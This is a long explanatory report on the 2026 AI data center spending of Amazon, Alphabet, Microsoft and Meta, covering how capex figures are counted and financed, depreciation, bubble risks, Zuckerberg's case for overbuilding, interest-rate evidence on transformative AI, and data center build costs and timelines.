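Meeting the 2026 guidance would require very high spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion that quarter to reach its range, and Meta needs to spend $49–59 billion, at least 40% more than in the third quarter. Microsoft has already fallen short once. It had forecast more than $50 billion for the third quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and it then cut its estimate for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Spending for the year could therefore finish below the forecasts even if no firm decides to cut back.

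Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. Jassy told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity did not allow for such a delay.

Some of the increase in spending covers higher component prices rather than extra equipment. These higher prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft originally planned to spend in 2026, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*.

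Oracle spends less than any of the four. It spent about $21 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025, and in December 2025 it told investors to expect about $50 billion for the following year, roughly what Alphabet now spends in a quarter. The main Chinese firms spend even less. Alibaba planned to spend less over three years than Amazon spent between July and September 2026. Even if Alibaba spent four times what it planned, its yearly total would be about a third of Amazon's. ByteDance, which created TikTok, was planning to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025.

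### Why published totals differ

Reports give different totals for the same firm and period, partly because some include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases on credit. Fitzgerald includes them in his figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon's third-quarter spending. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter, and the leases probably explain most of the difference. Meta's total includes the principal it repays on finance leases.

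Accounting changes can also alter a company's forecast when its plans stay the same. In July 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that an accounting change would lower the company's guidance for the year from $190 billion to about $175 billion, though its plans were "unchanged". Without that explanation, the difference looks like a cut of about $15 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year can also cause confusion because it starts in July, so the company calls the third quarter of 2026 the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

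Amazon's $220 billion in spending covers robots and satellites as well as chips, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). If its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), kept its third-quarter share of 65% of that spending all year, it would get about $143 billion. Even that figure overstates AI spending, since AWS also stores files and runs websites.

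The largest figures quoted are for commitments, which are promises to buy or rent in the future. Alphabet told investors that at the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), these contracts run past 2031 and cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, which are unrelated to data centers. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of Alphabet's capital spending at the 2026 rate.

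Adding Alphabet's commitments to forecasts of its capex would count some spending twice, because the cost of a server ordered in 2026 moves from commitments to capex when Alphabet takes delivery. The commitments are more useful as a measure of how hard it would be for Alphabet to change its plans.

### Counting the same data center twice

OpenAI and Anthropic also announce spending plans, but these overlap heavily with the capital spending of the companies that rent them data centers. Suppose Oracle spends $10 billion on a data center and OpenAI agrees to pay $15 billion to use it for five years. Journalists could report $25 billion of AI investment, but both sums are for the same data center, which cost $10 billion to build. OpenAI's payments cover that cost, plus Oracle's electricity, staff, interest and profit.

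In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, about $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $38 billion from Amazon. Anthropic's minimum payments add another $276.2 billion. Most of the hardware this money pays for appears, or will appear, in the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

Cloud providers report these same promises as a backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that the provider has not yet earned. Amazon reported an AWS backlog of $578 billion on its call. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results give an equivalent figure of $677 billion for its business customers, up 73% in a year, and Alphabet reported $567.7 billion. The three total about $1.8 trillion. If that includes all of Anthropic's minimum payments, Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, accounts for about 15% of the total.

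The companies' backlogs overlap a little because they are each other's customers. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed new AWS agreements with Meta, Oracle and Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Meta's payments to AWS help cover AWS's capex, and Meta separately reports capex for the data centers it builds itself.

The safest way to estimate physical investment is to count only spending by the owners of the buildings and chips, to avoid double counting. This method misses some projects because the owner may be a little-known partnership.

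### Cash, bonds and shares

Until recently the four firms could pay for all of this spending with cash from their ordinary business. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026, 29% more than in the year before, but its spending grew faster. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025 and $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, then to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June and minus $42.4 billion in the year to September.

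Fitzgerald's total for the four firms over the same twelve months is $62.4 billion, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the drop came in the latest quarter, as the figure to June was $150.6 billion. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the quarter. It also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

Free cash flow for a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, but the company had paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, partly to support sales of its own AI chips. Without those two items, it would have been close to zero. Over twelve months, Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion, down 73% from a year before.

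Alphabet covered the shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of notes, a kind of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares, Rijo reports. It raised more than four times the shortfall, presumably to prepare for larger bills in the fourth quarter. A year earlier, it had been buying back its own shares.

Meta is preparing to raise far more. In May, managers presented the board with three scenarios, which indicated that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, possibly starting as early as fall 2026 (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises*, 2026). By late October, Meta was planning to sell up to $95 billion of stock, which would be its largest share sale ever (Almazora, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, 2026).

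In the first offerings, Meta launched a sale of $22.5 billion of ordinary shares through forward agreements, which fix the terms at the outset and let a company deliver the shares and collect the money later. It also offered preferred stock that must convert into ordinary shares. This type of stock usually pays a fixed dividend until it converts. Both offerings let Meta raise large sums without adding to its ordinary debt.

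Selling new shares would normally weaken Zuckerberg's control of Meta. The company could have raised about $700 billion this way before he lost his majority of the votes, according to Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026). Meta is instead creating a class of non-voting stock, which takes effect on January 19, 2027. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) shows that companies holding Zuckerberg's shares had enough votes to approve it on their own. Rijo's *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (2026) reports that non-voting stock can let him keep 60.6% of the vote while Meta raises money from other investors. Shareholders who think Meta is spending too much can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but they can't outvote him.

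Smaller firms have to borrow on less favorable terms. As of the end of June, CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt repayments scheduled, including $4.4 billion due before the end of 2026. Its net interest expense for the first half of the year was $1.18 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

### Data centers on someone else's books

A company can also rent a data center that a partner builds. Meta owns 20% of ventures that are building data centers for it in Louisiana and Texas, at an expected cost of $41 billion. Its share is about $8.2 billion, which leaves nearly $33 billion to other investors. Most of the construction cost therefore never appears in Meta's capex, and Fitzgerald, who tracks these accounts for a living, isn't sure where the 20% will appear. Meta starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

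The arrangement appeals to Meta because it offers flexibility and keeps the loans off its balance sheet. Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025 for the Louisiana site, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the other 80%, and Meta's first lease runs for only four years, with options to extend. Meta still bears part of the risk, because it may owe the investors a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost value.

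Alphabet has similarly guaranteed or otherwise backed $98.5 billion of obligations for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and must pay if the tenants don't. Lenders who would hesitate to finance a building for a young AI company are much more willing when Alphabet backs the rent. The guarantees cost Alphabet almost nothing as long as the tenants pay. If AI companies began to fail, Alphabet would have to pay on the guarantees while its own cloud business was losing customers.

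### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money returns to the companies that spend it, because they invest in their own customers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Google's revenue backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

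This kind of deal isn't necessarily suspect. Anthropic has other investors and real customers, and a supplier that knows the business well may be a sensible shareholder. But the supplier's sales and the value of its investment both depend on the customer's success, so good news about one can be mistaken for independent confirmation of the other.

In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income, more than three times the operating profit of AWS. Most of it came from the same investments. These gains are mainly increases in the estimated value of shares Amazon still holds, which raise its reported profit but don't provide cash for construction.

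Such gains can reverse. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after a $10.9 billion gain in the same quarter of 2025. Operating profit and cash flow, which exclude these gains and losses, are better guides to whether the data centers are earning enough to justify their cost.

### What a year's spending adds to later costs

Accountants call the yearly deductions for capex depreciation, and those for the 2026 spending will weigh on profits into the 2030s and beyond.

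If the four firms spend $730 billion in 2026 and divide it the way Alphabet divides its technical infrastructure spending, 65% would go to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. Servers and networking would cost $474.5 billion, or about $79 billion a year spread over six years. The data centers would cost $255.5 billion, or about $10 billion a year if they last 25 years. One year of spending would therefore add about $89 billion to annual costs, excluding electricity, staff and interest.

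AWS took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, took in $33.2 billion. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from about $15 billion a year earlier, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). At that rate, the three together take in roughly $440 billion a year, about five times the $89 billion in added depreciation. Their annual revenue rose by about $155 billion over the past year, also more than the added depreciation.

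But each further year of spending adds its own depreciation. If the four firms spent $730 billion every year for six years, they would be deducting about $536 billion a year by the end, more than the three clouds' combined revenue today. If the servers last three years instead of six, the depreciation added in the first year nearly doubles to $168 billion. Meta, which accounts for about a fifth of the spending, has to earn most of its money back through advertising and its own AI products.

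Revenue from AI alone is harder to measure because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and databases. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion then to more than $30 billion by April 2026. Adding these figures to cloud revenue would again count some money twice, because the developers spend much of their revenue on renting computing from cloud companies.

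Profits don't yet reflect much of this spending. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% in the third quarter, to $8.4 billion, while its capital spending rose 114%, to six times the depreciation. A firm starts deducting the cost of a building or server only when it puts it to use, so money spent on an unfinished data center hasn't yet reduced profit.

### Signs of a bubble

An investment boom is a bubble when the income from what people have built can't justify the cost, so the boom depends on them continuing to put money in. In the third quarter, AWS spent $51.1 billion on capital projects, more than its $46.0 billion of revenue. Few businesses can do that for long, and AWS can only because Amazon has other income and can borrow.

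The older businesses that supply that income are less steady than they were. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Some analysts fear that AI answers are replacing the searches that carry Google's advertisements. If so, Alphabet's AI spending would be undermining its best product. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after the results, its worst day ever, and Amazon's fell by about 7% the next evening.

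Meta's operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter, as costs rose by 68% and revenue grew by only 26%, according to Meta (2026). The company says its new AI system, Muse, needs a great deal of computing power and should become profitable after its cost efficiency improves more than tenfold over the next year. This forecast may well prove right, since AI has become cheaper very quickly in the past, but Muse currently costs too much to run.

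The backlog is also weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests. An established bank or drug company that signs a contract already has the money to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay out of revenue they expect to earn, or capital they expect to raise, over many years. When a cloud company invests in one of them, it funds a small part of the demand for its own services.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the industry's leading supplier, told CNBC in October 2026 that "the demand of the capital is much greater than the availability of the capital." He has good reason to want his customers better funded, so it seems unlikely that he would invent a shortage.

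### Signs of lasting demand

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are using the capacity as soon as it is built. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were "gobbling it up". Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, even as the company spent $45.2 billion in a quarter. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, companies laid fiber-optic cable that went unused for years.

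Growth has also sped up, although it usually slows in businesses this large. AWS sales rose by 39.3% from a year earlier, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and Azure's rose by 48%. AWS made $17.8 billion of operating profit in the quarter, up from $11.4 billion, after deducting depreciation on equipment already in use. Much of that profit comes from older, cheaper capacity, so the margin may shrink, but from a healthy level.

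Large companies outside the AI industry are a growing part of the demand. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, the Amazon service that gives customers access to many developers' models, grew nearly sevenfold in a year. Amazon didn't give a dollar figure, so the increase may still be small if spending started from a low base. Microsoft has sold businesses more than 30 million Copilot seats. These customers don't depend on venture capital, and they can cancel a tool that doesn't work.

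Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. He thinks it could reach $1 trillion in five to ten years, which would require growth of about 40% a year over five years or 18% a year over ten. The ten-year path looks plausible for a business that is growing by 39%, but AWS would take much longer to recover what it has spent.

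Both arguments can be right about different years. The data centers that opened in 2026 are useful and in strong demand. But the 2026 spending also covers data centers that will open later, and chips that will need to generate revenue until about 2032. Full data centers today don't show whether AI developers will be able to afford the rent then.

### What would force cuts

The companies would have to cut spending if they could no longer raise money, or if a very large customer could no longer pay. A fall in share prices alone would not force them to. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day and didn't change its plans, and Zuckerberg can't lose a shareholder vote at Meta.

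If lenders and investors stopped providing new money, Amazon would have to cut its capital spending by about a fifth from the past year's level to cover it with operating cash flow. Alphabet would have to cut its third-quarter rate by about 18%, roughly to its level in the spring of 2026. These cuts would be painful, but far from a collapse in spending. Purchase commitments would make them harder, because a company that has promised to buy chips can't easily save money by refusing delivery. A firm like CoreWeave has less flexibility because it must repay its existing loans even if it can't get new ones.

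A large AI developer failing to raise money would do more damage. If OpenAI or Anthropic missed its payments, its cloud suppliers would lose revenue and write down their investments at the same time. Some of Alphabet's guarantees could also come due if the developer rented the buildings they cover. Lenders would then reassess every other project with a similar tenant. The cloud suppliers could rent the empty machines to someone else, but probably at a lower price, which would make the next data center harder to justify.

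A cheaper way of running AI could have the same effect without a default. If models needed a tenth of the computing power for the same work and customers didn't want ten times as much work, the industry would have built too much. So far customers have responded to cheaper AI by using far more of it. For example, the amount of text that models process on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year. The companies are betting that this will continue and have signed contracts into the 2030s.

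## How far the stated aim explains the spending

A company might spend this much on data centers without believing that superintelligence is near. It may be meeting today's demand for cloud computing and AI services, betting that AI will become far more capable, or worrying that its rivals will get ahead. Stating a bold aim can also help it hire scientists and raise money, whatever its managers privately think of the chances. Several of these explanations can apply to one company, but each predicts something different about which companies spend, when they spend, and what they say about it.

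### What executives tell investors

Statements to investors deserve more weight than essays because shareholders can sue if those statements are misleading, although US law protects forecasts that carry a suitable warning. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Alphabet discussed their third-quarter results in October 2026. Of the four largest builders, Meta used the word most, according to a chart in Fitzgerald's *Platformonomics TGIF #144* (2026).

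The abridged Chinese translation of Zuckerberg's opening remarks that 刘 (2026) published in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* mentions superintelligence nine times. Seven of the nine mentions refer to "personal superintelligence", Meta's phrase for what its Muse agent is meant to become. He made a claim about where the technology is heading only once, when he said he believed that continued scaling would achieve superintelligence. Shopping is the most common use of Muse so far, though only a little over a quarter of its users shop with it.

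The written results, which companies must also submit to the US securities regulator, differ in the same way. Zuckerberg's statement, which Veiga (2026) quotes in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, opens with progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". Nadella's statement in Microsoft's results is about helping organizations to "build and own their own intelligence", which describes a product for sale.

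| Firm | "Superintelligence" on the October 2026 call | Main reason given for the spending | Capex as a share of third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0 | Demand for AWS, which it expects to grow by more than 40% a year | 39% |
| Alphabet | 0 | Infrastructure to support its investments in AI | About 41% |
| Microsoft | Fewer than Meta | Demand that exceeds supply | 49% |
| Meta | At least 9 | Capacity for Muse, for business customers and for its own apps | 54% |

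*The shares are calculated from the firms' reported capex and revenue. Alphabet's revenue is approximate.*

Meta talks the most about superintelligence and spends the most relative to its revenue, but Microsoft spends nearly as large a share. Amazon's spending looks low as a share of revenue partly because that revenue includes a huge retail business. Amazon does not use the word "superintelligence", yet it spends more than twice as much as Meta in dollars.

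### Whose demand it is

If present demand fully explained the spending, new capacity would fill as soon as it opened, and companies would build roughly what customers had ordered. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Microsoft plans to go from about 12 gigawatts of data centers to more than 38 by 2032 and is still turning customers away, according to a Bloomberg report that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *'Business as Usual' in AI*. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Nadella told investors the number of Copilot customers paying by usage had grown more than 75% in one quarter. Jassy said that customers who adopt AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary storage and computing.

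Some of this demand, however, comes from developers that are trying to build superintelligence or something close to it. At their announced values, Anthropic's minimum payments and OpenAI's 2025 agreements with Microsoft and Amazon make up about 30% of the $1.8 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. So Amazon can justify its budget by pointing to customer demand even when the customer is buying because it believes in far more capable AI. The other 70% or so is still a very large amount of business that doesn't depend on these two companies.

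Present demand explains less of Meta's spending. In October 2025, Meta did not sell computing to outsiders, though Zuckerberg told investors that companies asked for it almost every week. It had plenty of internal demand, however. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he called its apps and advertising business "compute-starved" because so much capacity was going to research. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that spending would grow in every area in 2026 but that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs were growing most.

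### Building ahead of demand

A company betting on much more capable AI would likely build capacity before it has customers for it. Zuckerberg described such a plan on the same call. He said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases.

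By October 2026 Zuckerberg was justifying the spending mainly with a product, Muse. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within about six weeks, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Meta plans to take a commission from merchants on what people buy through Muse, and to charge heavy users and businesses a subscription. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's apps, as Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The apps already earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user. Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people.

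The same machines can train a frontier model, choose advertisements or run a shopping agent. Zuckerberg rightly presents this flexibility as an advantage, but it also means that nobody can work out a company's motive from what it buys. A data center designed only to prepare for superintelligence would look much like one designed for a popular assistant.

### Rivals and recruits

If companies are spending because they fear their rivals, their budgets should rise together, and in 2026 they did. Between January and July, Amazon's forecast for the year rose from $200 billion to $220 billion, the midpoint of Alphabet's range from $180 billion to $200 billion, and the midpoint of Meta's from $125 billion to $137.5 billion. Fitzgerald's figures for Microsoft also rose, from an estimate of at least $140 billion to guidance of $175 billion. Growing demand and more expensive components would also have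 raised all four budgets, so the pattern isn't conclusive evidence that rivalry drove the spending.

The history of Meta's laboratory is better evidence of rivalry. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025, Zuckerberg personally contacted hundreds of researchers and engineers. The Wall Street Journal called this "a frenzied effort to play catch-up", as quoted in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive and some of his best people. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta also offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. Meta adopted its most ambitious aim when it had fallen behind. When it raised its spending plans that October, Zuckerberg explained, "We want to make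 sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

The name of Meta's laboratory may have helped with hiring, since a scientist with several very large offers might choose the employer with the most ambitious project. But if the aim had been enough to attract people, Meta wouldn't have needed to pay so much. Siegler, in *Super Ultra Megaintelligence™*, considers the argument over the labels "AGI" and "superintelligence" to be mostly marketing, with some strategy behind it.

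Investors seem harder to impress with talk of superintelligence. Meta's shares plunged after the October 2025 call, on which Zuckerberg told investors to prepare for it. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the shares rose after the October 2026 results, when investors were looking at revenue growth and the early success of the new AI tools. Meta's operating profit fell by 37%, but it would have risen by 11% without a $9.9 billion legal settlement. Alphabet sold new shares in a quarter when it didn't mention superintelligence to investors.

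A bold aim probably matters more to a young company like OpenAI, whose investors are counting on profits that are years away. Large technology firms may talk about superintelligence because it helps them recruit and raise money, but that can hardly explain their spending, since Meta could state the same aim while spending much less than $140 billion a year.

### The case for building too much

In a September 2025 interview, Zuckerberg accepted that AI might be a bubble but defended Meta's spending. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta had recently committed at least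 $600 billion to US data centers and operations through 2028, according to another Fortune article (2025), so the loss he described would be about a third of that commitment.

His argument can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the company will need the capacity, L the loss if it needs the capacity and doesn't have it, and C the cost of capacity it turns out not to need. A company that builds has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. A company that holds back has an expected loss of p × L. Building is therefore the better choice if

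p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as saying that p must exceed C ÷ (C + L). Zuckerberg put no figure on L. If C is $200 billion and L is $2 trillion, the threshold is 200 ÷ 2,200, or about 9%. A company would be right to build even if it thought there was a 90% chance that the extra capacity would be wasted.

The cost of excess capacity also depends on what else the company can do with it. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would first use spare machines to improve recommendations and advertising, and could rent some to outsiders. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would take a loss from depreciation and would slow new construction until it needed the extra capacity. If recommendations, advertising and rentals recovered half of the $200 billion, C would fall to $100 billion and the threshold to about 5%.

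| Loss from lacking the capacity (L) | Threshold if C is $200 billion | Threshold if C is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 29% | 17% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 9% |
| $2 trillion | 9% | 5% |
| $5 trillion | 4% | 2% |

The threshold depends on L, the unobservable loss that a company would avoid by having the capacity. Zuckerberg reasons as if a company with enough computers is safe, but a company can build on time and still lose to a rival with better models. If four companies build, only one can win, and each has an equal chance, then having the capacity saves each of them an expected $500 billion instead of $2 trillion, and the threshold rises from 9% to 29%.

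The rule also makes the choice look more drastic than it is, because a company can decide in stages. Li said Meta was preparing data center sites so that it could add capacity quickly later, and signing partnerships that gave it options on future computing. Preparing a site costs far less than filling it with chips. If a company can learn more about p by waiting a year, it should sometimes wait even if p is already above the threshold.

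A loss of $200 billion would hurt Meta more now than when Zuckerberg described it. At the end of September 2025, the company had $44.4 billion in cash and securities and $28.8 billion of debt. A year later, it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. The simple rule counts each lost dollar equally, but a lost dollar matters more when a company is closer to running out of money.

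### Whether money says more than words

If a 10% chance of needing the capacity is enough to justify building it, heavy spending reveals very little about what a company believes about superintelligence. A company would build whether its managers saw a 10% or an 80% chance of superintelligence arriving in time to need the capacity. The chance of needing the capacity can also be high even if superintelligence is decades away, because the company may need it for other things, such as better advertising or a popular assistant.

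Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders expect superintelligence soon. If leaders who expect it would certainly spend heavily, and leaders who don't would have an 80% chance of doing so, then seeing heavy spending should raise the observer's estimate only to about 56%.

Spending is arguably better evidence of a company's beliefs than an essay about superintelligence, which anyone can write. Meta has let its free cash flow turn negative, prepared its largest stock sale ever and kept spending after its shares plunged. Over the year to September 2026, it cut its workforce by 15% while its capital spending rose by 80%. People who thought AI was a fad would not do this. Zuckerberg also has a large personal stake in Meta, so he would lose a great deal if he were wrong.

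That reply works well against the claim that the talk is only marketing. The spending is strong evidence that these companies expect computing power to be very valuable for at least the next several years. It doesn't show whether they expect that value to come from superintelligence or from selling AI much like today's to many more people. Amazon has also let its free cash flow turn negative, but it describes its spending as a response to customers.

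If Meta kept its advertising business short of computing power for years to favor research, or bought equipment useful only for training far larger models, a modest belief in superintelligence would no longer be enough to explain its choices. Zuckerberg's 2025 description of Meta's apps as short of computing power partly fits the first case, but he also said he wanted to end the shortage by building more capacity.

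### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer another way to find out what investors expect. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, takes its title from the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The paper argues that real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI. It uses that term for AI that would either greatly speed up economic growth or, if it escaped human control, threaten human survival. Rates should rise in both cases, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die have less reason still. Borrowers would therefore have to offer more interest to persuade anyone to save.

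Economists commonly write the relationship as

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, no extinction risk and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If growth went up to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction were 10%, it would be 13%.

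Real interest rates are far below these levels. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5% when Chow and colleagues published their essay in January 2023, and roughly 2.5% in 2025. They concluded from the low rates of 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The argument is much stronger against near-certainty of transformative AI than against a modest probability of it. Under the same formula, if investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 30% a year after 20 years, the 30-year real rate would be about 12%. If they thought the jump had a 10% chance, the rate would be only about 3.3%, compared with 3% if they ruled it out. A bond is worth very little to its owner in a future where everyone is rich, but a 10% chance of that future lowers the bond's price today by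 only about 9%, which adds a third of a percentage point to the annual rate over 30 years. So a company could give transformative AI a 10% chance and build heavily under the rule above, and its estimate would still be consistent with bond prices.

The rise in real interest rates of about one point since early 2023 is hard to interpret for the same reason. In this example, a rise of that size would match a chance of about 28%. But government deficits and central bank policy also move real rates, and borrowing to build data centers raises them whether or not the lenders believe in transformative AI.

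Critics also question whether people would behave as the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can bring entirely new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI led to treatments for aging, for example, a dollar might be worth more in the future than now, and people would save more. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might also save more. Both effects would lower interest rates, so low rates could be compatible with expecting transformative AI.

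The argument about extinction is even weaker. Few people who say they expect AI to be catastrophic seem to have withdrawn all their pension savings. Someone who fears a catastrophe but isn't sure it will happen still has to plan for surviving, and would regret having spent everything if they survived.

Markets may also be wrong about this. Pension funds, insurers and central banks hold many long-term bonds, often for reasons unrelated to technology. An investor who thinks rates are too low can borrow at a fixed rate and wait for them to rise, but that could take decades, and the investor might run out of money first. A large company is better placed to make this trade because it can put the money into data centers that earn some income in the meantime. If its leaders expect superintelligence within a few years, long-term loans at today's real rates are a bargain.

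## How money becomes computing power

A company that sets aside money for a data center in 2026 may wait until 2028 to use the computing power. It needs land, permits, electricity, buildings and chips, and a delay in any of them can leave the others idle. Builders shorten the wait by doing as much as they can at once, for example by ordering chips before the buildings are finished.

### From budget to first training run

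| Step | Usual time | Cost for one gigawatt of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Varies widely, but can start before the funding is in place | Land is part of the $14 billion below |
| Power | 2–3 years for a large new power plant | About $4 billion for transformers and on-site generation, also part of the $14 billion |
| Construction | 1–3.6 years to reach one gigawatt | $14 billion |
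| Chips | About six months for an order of up to $1 billion, longer for a whole gigawatt | $30 billion, including networking |
| Installation | A few weeks to three months | No separate estimate |
| First training run | Days to months | $170–340 million for 10²⁶ FLOP |

*Mostly Epoch AI's estimates. The power equipment figure uses Bernstein's percentages.*

The construction times run from groundbreaking to one gigawatt of total power, and some are builders' planned times rather than actual ones. Large sites open in stages, so the first building can be running long before the last one has a roof. Epoch AI dates these stages from permits and satellite images. Once an image shows a finished roof, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the building and starting it up will take another 150 days.

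Some companies build much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. At its Prometheus site in Ohio, Meta houses some of its chips in hurricane-rated tents made of waterproof fabric over an aluminum frame. A tent takes months to put up, compared with about four years for a traditional building, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* by measuredai.

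Chips also sit in warehouses and unfinished data centers before they are used. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. Sales were growing so fast that even a short delay left a large share of the world's chips uninstalled.

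The time a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600).

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for most training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 110 million H100-hours, which would cost $170–340 million. A one-gigawatt site could finish it in about four days if the job could use every chip efficiently. Developers instead train for months on part of a site. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

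### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates of the cost of one gigawatt of AI data center capacity range from $35 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein's 2025 estimate is the lowest. It works out at $5.9 million for each rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the surrounding infrastructure. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a newer estimate from Foxconn, a manufacturer of AI servers, for sites that use Nvidia's next generation of chips. These sites would have up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Nvidia gave the highest range, $50–60 billion, in 2025.

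| Estimate | Computing equipment | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Foxconn, June 2026 | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |

*The splits for Bernstein and Foxconn are calculated from their rack prices.*

The three estimates give similar costs for the buildings, power and cooling but different costs for the computing equipment. The cost of a gigawatt therefore depends mostly on what Nvidia and its competitors charge.

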